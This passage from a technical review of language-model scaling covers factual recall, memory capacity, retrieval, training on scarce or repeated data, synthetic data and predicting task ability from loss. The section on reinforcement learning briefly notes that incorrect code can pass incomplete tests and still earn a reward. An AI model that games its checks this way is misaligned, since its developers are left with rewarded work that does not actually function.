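By these constants, making a model ten times larger helps as much as switching to a topic with about 1,650 times as many published works.

Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in scores, and size alone explains 42%. Within a single model family, the figure rises to 74–94%, though each of those fits uses only three to six models. Differences in training probably explain much of the remaining variation. For example, two Llama models with 70 billion parameters each scored 0.61 and 0.45.

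Models make different kinds of errors at different points on the curve. Near the bottom, they fill in a template. For example, the smallest Llama model gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book with different years. In the middle, models often name a real paper but get some details wrong. Larger models also recall less famous work. The papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

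### Signal, noise and a weak measure of frequency

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by superposition, the crowding inside a model that Liu and Gore used to explain loss. When a model retrieves one fact, others that share its space interfere. Each fact corresponds to a direction in that space, and two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so this noise is weaker in a larger model. The signal for a fact grows with its frequency f in the training data, say as f^b. The model recalls the fact when the signal exceeds the noise:

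f^b > 1/√N

The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is b log f + ½ log N, so the formula for recall adds a term for topic frequency to a term for model size. The data are consistent with this account, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The account relies on several power laws that the experiment could not test separately, and Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid for convenience.

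The measure of frequency is the weakest part of the study. The study uses S, the number of published works on a topic, because the models' training data are mostly secret. A topic with more works also has more separate facts to learn, so a higher S does not mean that the training text repeated each fact more often. A model also has more correct answers to choose from on such a topic, which makes it easier to list ten real references. The study cannot separate these effects, and it covers only one kind of fact, in English.

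Extrapolation is therefore risky. The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, but their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of model sizes used in the fit.

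*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found a similar pattern with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The best models answered nearly all the common ones but only 22% to 28% of the most obscure. Across 93 models of known size, scores rose about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Release date made almost no difference once Li allowed for size, although newer models do much better than older ones of the same size on reasoning tests. Developers were generally using more training data over this period, so extra text may add few facts to a model whose size stays the same. The comparison is weaker because Li set the levels according to which models could answer, which builds in some of the pattern, and because cautious models lose points for declining to answer.

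### Facts that appear only once

A model can't work out an ordinary person's birthday from patterns in language. For arbitrary facts like this, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a lower limit on the rate of invented answers, based on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the number of items that appear once in a sample indicates how much is missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that always answers should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know.

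More text does not necessarily reduce this share, because it adds new rare names as well as repeating old ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, notes that in many collections a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports fewer invented answers after training that deliberately made a model overconfident about facts it had learned well. This training also made the model's probabilities less accurate.

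### About two bits per parameter

How often a fact appears in the training data affects how early a model learns it, but the model's size limits how many facts it can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit using invented people, which let the researchers know exactly how much there was to learn. A program randomly assigned each person a gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, then wrote these up as a short biography.

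One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, and an employer drawn from 263 carries about 8. The six attributes add up to 47.6 bits per person. The amount a model has stored about an employer ranges from zero, if it can only guess, to the full 8 bits, if it is certain of the right answer. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore measured the loss on names and attributes, excluding the filler words around them, and converted it into bits.

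Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one statement of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a web collection may contain thousands of exposures to a famous fact. Varied wording also matters. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on one fixed biography per person could recite the text but almost never answer questions about it.

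At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Ordinary training is unlikely to fill that capacity. By a rough calculation, 14 billion bits would cover the six attributes of about 290 million people, not counting their names. At about 70 tokens per biography, 1,000 exposures for each person would take about 20 trillion tokens, comparable to the whole training set of a leading model.

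Other text competes for the same capacity. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens came from biographies that appeared too rarely for the model to learn. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without this junk. With 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

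Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much each model could compress them. Their figure covers everything a model retains, while Allen-Zhu and Li's covers facts that it can use to answer questions. Real facts are also less random than the data in either test, since many can be partly guessed from others.

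### Looking facts up

A developer can also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches a collection of documents and reads the results before it answers. This helps most with the facts the model remembers least well. When Gu and colleagues gave a 2.2-billion-parameter model a passage from its own training data that contained the answer, its accuracy rose from 28% to 53% on questions from Google searches and from 23% to 59% on questions about Wikipedia articles. The gap in accuracy between rare and frequent answers narrowed, particularly on the Wikipedia questions, but did not close.

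Irrelevant passages make a model's answers less accurate. A 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 49% of the Google questions correctly when given only the right passage, 45% when one irrelevant passage followed it, and 38% when four did. Given only an irrelevant passage, it answered 19% correctly, compared with 23% from memory.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied how to divide text between training and lookup. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and set aside other text from the same source as a searchable collection. A separate search model, the same in every test, picked out five passages for each question. Their formula for the loss on the correct answer subtracts a gain from lookup:

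L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − G × log(1 + ηR)

P is the loss without lookup and has the same form as the Chinchilla formula. R is the number of searchable tokens, and η is a fitted constant. G depends on model size and on training tokens per parameter. On seven of the nine tests, G was larger for smaller models and for models with less training.

With a searchable collection of one token per parameter, models achieved a median of 91% of the largest observed gain, and collections up to 20 times larger added little. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the smaller collection is a random sample of 1 billion tokens, which would miss most rare facts. Some of the gain may therefore come from related material that makes the right answer more likely without stating it.

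Models also benefited from looking up text they had already trained on. For models with at least 728 million parameters, the gain was 72% to 92% as large as the gain from searching new documents.

Singh and colleagues also used their fitted formulas to estimate that each searchable token could replace more than one training token once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter, well below the Chinchilla ratio of 20. They found that the best division between training and searchable data depended on the task and the measure. Smaller, lightly trained models gained most in the probability they gave to the correct answer, while larger and better-trained ones gained most in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The token estimate leaves out running costs. A developer pays for training once, but lookup adds computation to every query.

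## Making limited data go further

Web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, according to estimates that Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Under the Chinchilla formula, every increase in compute requires more unique data, so developers who follow it will eventually run short, as those working in most languages other than English already have. Developers who run short can repeat their text, relax their filters, mix in other kinds of data or use models to generate more text.

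### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. In one set of runs, they fixed the total number of tokens and varied how many were unique. They trained their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, on four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained on one pass through 178 billion. A smaller model's average score on 19 language tasks did not drop significantly with up to about four passes.

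Later passes are worth less. Suppose a model picks up a fixed fraction of the information left in a text each time it reads it. Each pass is then worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and the total is a geometric series. Muennighoff and colleagues approximate this total with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

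U is the unique data, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15.4. For 100 billion unique tokens and five passes, R is 4:

D′ = 100 + 100 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−4/15.4)) ≈ 452 billion

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 93% |
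| 5 | 500 billion | 452 billion | 90% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 66% |
| 41 | 4.1 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 37% |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 trillion | Approaches 0% |

By this formula, the 41st pass adds about 8% as much as the first. Its estimates for large numbers of passes are probably too high, because the formula doesn't allow for repetition doing harm. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs in which it clearly did harm when they fitted the formula. Some models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through and had a much higher loss than the formula predicted.

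### When further passes do harm

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on new text. Kim and colleagues caused overfitting by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text. A model with 300 million parameters improved over the first passes through the data and then got worse. Increasing model size also eventually hurt performance, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even though the researchers chose the best number of passes for each.

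Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. The simplest version is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, but each repeat also increases the last term, a penalty that is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. P is a fitted constant. On Lovelace and colleagues' own multi-pass runs, this formula explains 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with three more constants, in which the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, explains 99%.

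The table applies that longer version to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens.

| Passes | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Going from eight passes to 16 lowers the data term by 0.15 but raises the penalty by 0.35, so the model ends up worse.

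The two teams disagree about how to use extra compute when there is no extra data. Muennighoff and colleagues would use most of it for more passes over the data, because in their fit extra parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens. Lovelace and colleagues find that beyond a certain compute budget, it is better to train a larger model for fewer passes. They tested both plans with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. Their model, with 2.2 billion parameters, reached a loss of about 2.88 after three passes, while the 950-million-parameter model chosen by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula reached about 2.96 after seven.

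Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla formula. The constants that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated from DeepMind's training runs explain only 71% of the variation among Lovelace and colleagues' single-pass runs. Constants fitted to the newer runs explain 99%, and with them the effective-data formula also favours larger models. But refitting does not change the result of a direct comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which the model with 27% fewer parameters and more passes had the lower loss. That comparison used 25 billion unique tokens, 50 times as many as the newer test. It is still unclear which advice holds for large training runs.

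Bryant and Liu (2026) propose a formula with three sources of error in *Practical Scaling Laws*:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a / N^α + b / T^β + c × N^γ / D^δ

T is the total number of tokens processed, D is the number of unique tokens, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The overfitting part does not depend on the number of passes, because Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss reached at any point in training, assuming that a developer would keep the model from that point. Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end of training, which extra passes can raise.

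Bryant and Liu tested how well different formulas predicted the results of larger or more compute-heavy runs from runs that used less compute. Their own formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests, which covered images, physics simulations and language.

The same formula can be used to weigh the price of data against the price of compute. In one calculation with a fixed budget, the best plan for cheap web text is to train a model with 4.4 billion parameters for about three passes over the data. If data becomes a thousand times more expensive relative to compute, as it might when experts label every example, the best plan is to train a model with 210 million parameters for about 1,250 passes. Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so these results show the direction of the change, not exact values to use in practice. They don't contradict the results of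 Lovelace and colleagues, who hold the dataset fixed and add compute, because here buying data uses up most of the budget.

### Training methods that resist overfitting

Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, which makes memorising harder. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the data for each model size, loss fell steadily toward an estimated limit of 3.43 as models grew, whereas before it had risen in larger models.

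This seems to conflict with Bryant and Liu's formula, in which every fixed dataset has a model size beyond which results get worse. But their formula describes a single training recipe, and Kim and colleagues changed the recipe as models grew. Lovelace and colleagues' results also suggest that the recipe matters, since raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced their penalty constant P by about 70%. The same change raised the loss of models that made only one pass through the data, so strong weight decay is useful mainly when compute is plentiful and data is scarce.

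Kim and colleagues got a further gain from ensembles, in which they combined the predictions of several models trained on the same text from different random starting points. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimate that combining ensembles with larger models and strong weight decay would match the standard approach with 5.17 times less data if the number and size of the models were unlimited. More practically, they trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

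Hiding some of the input also helps. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model on each passage in two forms, one intact and one with randomly chosen tokens masked. The model predicts the next token in both, and training reduces a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = L(intact) + λ × L(masked)

When parts of a passage are masked, a model can't rely on having memorised its details. With 100 million unique tokens and strong weight decay already in place, masking lowered the loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data, though it requires extra computation in every training step. Their largest gain on a downstream task was on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%,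 only five points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The same experiments help explain why diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked tokens anywhere in a passage, had been reported to learn more from repeated text than ordinary language models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result with standard weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. Strong weight decay lowered the losses to 3.48 and 3.42, putting the ordinary model slightly ahead. Much of the reported advantage therefore came from comparing diffusion models with poorly tuned ordinary ones.

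Xu and colleagues also argue that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong shape for scarce data. It adds separate terms for model size and data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In their experiments, large models gained more. Their alternative, called SoftQ, puts both quantities in one bracket:

L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Model size limits the loss when the model is small, so extra data barely matters. As the model grows, data becomes the limit, and ρ sets how sharp the change is. Fitted to runs with 100 to 300 million unique tokens, SoftQ predicted the results at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.033 for the effective-data formula. SoftQ predicts the best loss a developer can reach by tuning the number of passes over the data, but not how many passes are needed to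 reach it.

### Mixing scarce and plentiful data

Developers rarely train on a scarce dataset alone. They usually mix it with general text, and then only the scarce part has to repeat. At Apple, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied such mixtures in more than 2,000 training runs for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They combined German with English, for example, and mathematical web pages with ordinary ones. The number of passes through the scarce text is:

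r = h × D_total / D_scarce

One model with 539 million parameters trained on about 54 billion tokens in total, but the scarce text, German, had only 50 million tokens available. The model did best when German made up 1.9% of the mixture, or about 20 passes over the German text. Across the experiments, the best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Larger models overfitted sooner but still achieved lower losses on the scarce text.

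Sedova and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the general text, which keeps supplying new material and discourages memorising. But Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

The added data can be different from the scarce data. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English text with Python code, and its average score on English tasks did not fall. They suggest that doubling a dataset with code and then training on it for four passes could be as good as having eight times as much unique data. They got that estimate by multiplying results from two separate experiments.

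### Quality as a substitute for quantity

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) add a measure of data quality, Q, to the Chinchilla formula in *Scaling Laws Revisited*:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ)

Q is 1 for clean data and 0.9 if a tenth of the tokens are corrupt. The constant γ determines how much corruption matters. The justification is partly statistical. If a fraction η of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, D examples are worth about D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. Flipping 10% of the labels is therefore like losing 36% of the data, and flipping half leaves nothing to learn. When Subramanyam and colleagues corrupted translation data and web text at seven levels, the effective amount of data fell more slowly than Q did. *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (2024) had earlier adjusted the token count for the text's diversity and how synthetic it seemed.

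Random corruption is much simpler than the differences between real web pages. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 datasets, which they made from a large web crawl by filtering, removing duplicates or rewriting. These treatments changed the scaling law's exponents as well as its coefficients, and the ranking of datasets depended on scale. A single Q can't describe this, because in Subramanyam and colleagues' formula the cleaner of two equally large datasets is better at every scale. Ardalani and colleagues warn that the treatment that does best in small experiments is often the wrong one for a large run.

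Strict filters keep the best text but leave less of it, so a long training run has to repeat it more. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web collection, ranked by a quality score, with a broader selection from roughly the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the strict filter and 2.33 with the broader one.

Larger models may benefit from looser filters even without repetition. In single-pass training, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that it was best to keep the top 3% of documents for training runs below 10^21 operations, 10% around 10^22 and 30% beyond 10^23. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) used a different quality score and found no clear trend after accounting for noise in the results. It suggests that the findings differ because the first study relied on extrapolation.

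In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. A model with 15 million parameters did better on four of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text after enough passes through the data. Adding documents with shuffled words even helped large models, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

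These results concern the lowest loss a dataset can give with unlimited compute. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the model trained on them had very little to learn from, whereas filtering the whole web leaves trillions. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that, for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake filtered text at around 10^30 operations, more than a million times the compute used for Chinchilla. With less compute, filtering can still be the better choice.

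### Text written by models

A developer can also have a model rewrite web pages as clearer prose, as questions and answers, or as textbook chapters. Ardalani and colleagues tried all three and found that mixtures of rewritten and natural text consistently beat either kind alone, though the best proportions changed with scale.

Synthetic text can also make up for a shortage of text in a particular language. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models with Synthetic Data*, Kiyomaru, Oda and colleagues (2026) had only a small share of the Japanese web text they needed to fill a fixed token budget. Filling the rest with Japanese text written by models worked better than repeating the real text or adding English, and almost as well as using only real Japanese text. However, the models that wrote the text had already learned fluent Japanese from other data, so part of the benefit came indirectly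 from a larger training set.

Many researchers worry that models trained on the output of other models will deteriorate, which they call model collapse. Rare material is the first to disappear. If a word makes up one in a million words of a text, a model that has learned this frequency perfectly still has a 37% chance of never using the word in a million words of output. A model trained only on that output cannot learn the word. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and then trained each new generation on text from the one before. The predictions got worse over the generations, but keeping 10% of the original text in the mixture made the decline much smaller.

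The main reply to concerns about model collapse is that developers keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared two approaches, replacing the data in each generation and adding the new text to the old. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the error due to noise never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.6) times its first-generation value. Their experiments with small language models followed the same pattern. Developers can also discard bad output before training on it. Neither remedy guarantees that synthetic text will improve a model, and both are harder to apply when a web crawl contains unlabelled model output.

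### Learning from problems with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is correct, so a model can produce its own training examples through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. People still have to supply the problems and the checks, but they don't have to write worked solutions.

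DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported a large gain from this method in January 2025. It started with a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters and trained it on checkable problems without worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned, because a model can't learn from successful attempts if it never produces any. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 47% chance of producing a correct answer in a batch of 64 attempts, but the chance falls to 0.6% if it succeeds once in 10,000 tries. DeepSeek's model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning began. The method also needs reliable checks, because incorrect code can pass incomplete tests and earn a reward. Essays and historical arguments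 may have no reliable automatic check.

### Which gains hold at large scale

DeepSeek measured its gain on one of the largest models of the time, but most of the evidence on scarce pretraining data comes from much smaller runs, as the table shows.

| Method | Source | Largest model | Most unique data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 44 billion tokens |
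| Filtering and rewriting | Ardalani and colleagues | 8 billion | 200 billion |
| Raw web text | Mohri and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 billion |
| Fewer passes, larger model | Lovelace and colleagues | 5 billion | 800 million |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million in the main tests |
| Masked inputs | Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Repeating scarce text in a mixture | Sedova and colleagues | 805 million | 2.5 billion scarce tokens |

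Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so even the largest of these experiments is far below the scale at which a shortage of text would matter most. The best-supported result on repetition is that making a few passes over the same data does little harm. The fivefold reduction in the data needed from using ensembles and weight decay is much less certain. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves imply that it would persist with more data, but they measured it mainly on 200 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of a leading model's training set.

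## From lower error to ability on tasks

Most experiments on scarce data measure loss, but people judge a model by whether it completes a task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^20. The loss per step is −log p, the same formula as for a token.

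| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 97% | 0.03 | 54% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

In a task of 20 independent steps that must all succeed, a small improvement in the success rate per step, from 90% to 97%, raises success on the whole task from 12% to 54%, and reaching 99% raises it to 82%. The much larger improvement from 50% to 80% per step raises it only from almost zero to about 1%. If the loss per step followed a power law with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor, going from 90% to 97% would take about 63 times as much data, and going from 90% to 99% about 2,500 times as much.

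For a given accuracy per step, the calculation underestimates a model's chance of success on many real tasks. The model's errors tend to cluster in the hardest problems, and it can sometimes detect and correct its mistakes.

### Predicting accuracy from loss

Developers would like to know how accurate a large model will be before they pay to train it. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, make the prediction in two steps. They start with a formula of the same shape as Chinchilla's, which predicts the task loss, L, from model size and training tokens. Task loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer to a test question. It is a negative log probability divided by the length of the answer in bytes. An S-shaped curve then converts task loss into accuracy:

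accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

On a multiple-choice test, b is roughly the accuracy of guessing, and a is the difference between that and the best possible score. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k, which is negative, sets the steepness. With four choices, b is 0.25 and a is at most 0.75. If k were −10 and L₀ were 0.8, losses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 would give accuracies of 34%, 63% and 91%. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss would then shift the predicted accuracy by about nine points near the midpoint, where accuracy changes fastest, but by only about two points at a loss of 0.5.

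Bhagia and colleagues fitted both formulas to 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used the fits to predict the scores of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the large ones. On four of eight multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within two percentage points for both models, and the average error over all eight was about four points. Errors were generally larger on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated more near the end of training. The team had left out two popular tests, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because their results were too noisy, so the average somewhat overstates the method's accuracy.

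At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the intermediate loss and predict accuracy directly from training compute C:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and the formula assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The 20-step task gives a formula of the same shape because −log(p^20) is 20 times the loss per step. If the loss per step falls as a power of compute, −log Q does too. Krajewski and colleagues do not explain why their formula works, and real tests mix questions of very different difficulty.

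Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In their comparison, its average error was about 2% of the true accuracy, against more than 6% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the two-step method's worse results to errors in the predicted loss, which carry over into the predicted accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with errors of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data. Different formulas and training set-ups may explain the conflict. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, so it can't predict when an ability will first appear.

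In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a method that needs no new training runs because it uses the scores of many published models on many tests. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few underlying abilities can account for most of the differences in scores. The method estimates these abilities, relates them to training compute within each family of models, and fits a curve from the abilities to performance on the task of interest. It lets families differ in how much ability they gain from the same compute, so it can allow for differences in their data. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, point out that such methods need informative scores from many models. On the hardest tests, small models may all score about the same.

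### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models do no better than random guessing up to a certain scale and then do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. If abilities do appear this suddenly, it is hard to predict from experiments with small models and datasets what larger ones will do.

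Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric often creates the jump. An arithmetic test that accepts only fully correct answers resembles the 20-step task, because every digit has to be right. Accuracy on long answers seemed to jump as GPT-3 models grew, while scores that gave partial credit improved smoothly.

A pass mark has the same effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, but the pass-fail result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses a threshold. Small test sets can also hide early progress. A model with 80% accuracy per step completes 1.2% of 20-step problems, so it has a 31% chance of solving none in a test of 100.

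Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two collections of exam questions with continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer. Performance still improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet among the tasks that the metric argument does not explain. The survey also disputes how the 2023 paper counted emergent abilities, since an ability would not have counted as emergent if four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%.

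Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. It scored each model by its loss on the worst token in an answer. Although this measure is continuous, the scores fell into separate clusters. Greater scale might therefore raise the probability that a model learns a skill, and a developer who trains only one model of each size would see a jump.

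*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. This is weaker evidence because these measures describe the text a model produces, not its success at a task.

The metric argument is more useful to forecasters than to users. A user who needs all 20 steps of a task to be correct will find that one model usually fails and a somewhat better one usually succeeds, whichever measure a researcher plots. A forecaster can use the smooth measure to predict the change, but only if they choose the right measure in advance and know how it converts into success on the task.

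### How often the curves are regular

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On just 18 of them (39%), performance followed a simple, predictable curve as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before improving steeply.

The 39% figure applies to one set of models and tasks. An S-shaped curve fits the tasks with steep improvement fairly well, so performance on them may be partly predictable with a different formula. Some of the irregularity also comes from the test set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one group of models but improved cleanly in another. The two groups differed in architecture, and their versions of the test offered different numbers of answer choices. Performance on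 BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one group because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) screened 11 tests and found that scores on eight improved clearly with more compute. Accuracy on WinoGrande stayed at 50.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy on BoolQ fell. The remaining test, COPA, had only 100 questions and was too noisy to use. Screening gives developers better tests for comparing models, but it does not help them predict the abilities that the discarded tests were meant to measure.

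Hu and colleagues replaced fixed formulas with a small neural network that predicts accuracy. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 public training runs tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the accuracies from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens of held-out text, and predicts the remaining accuracies.

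| | Neural network | S-shaped formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in accuracy | 1.99 points | 3.56 points |
| Correctly picks the better of two runs | 76.6% | 63.7% |

The formula did worse even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a developer would have to predict. About 90% of the network's advantage came from using past accuracy curves in place of a fixed formula, and about 10% from the token probabilities. The network also predicted accuracy on 13 tasks left out of its training, and for models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it had been trained only on data from models with up to 1 billion.

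The network works only once a training run has started, so it is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run than to predicting what ten times as much data would do. Hu and colleagues tested it only on tasks with a fixed set of answers. It was still wrong about which run would finish ahead almost a quarter of the time, and its average error on BoolQ was more than five points.

### Equal loss on different data

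Models with equal loss can have equal ability on a task even when that ability is hard to predict from loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in models trained on the same collection of educational web pages. They varied model size, training length, architecture and training settings, then gave the models six multiple-choice tests. For each test, scores plotted against loss lay close to a single curve, though some of the curves were irregular. The models had only 4 million to 268 million parameters, which limits what the experiment can show about advanced abilities.

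The pattern depends on keeping the composition of the training data fixed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, had compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They related a model's loss on general text to its loss on correct test answers:

L(answers) = K × (L(text) − E(text))^κ + E(answers)

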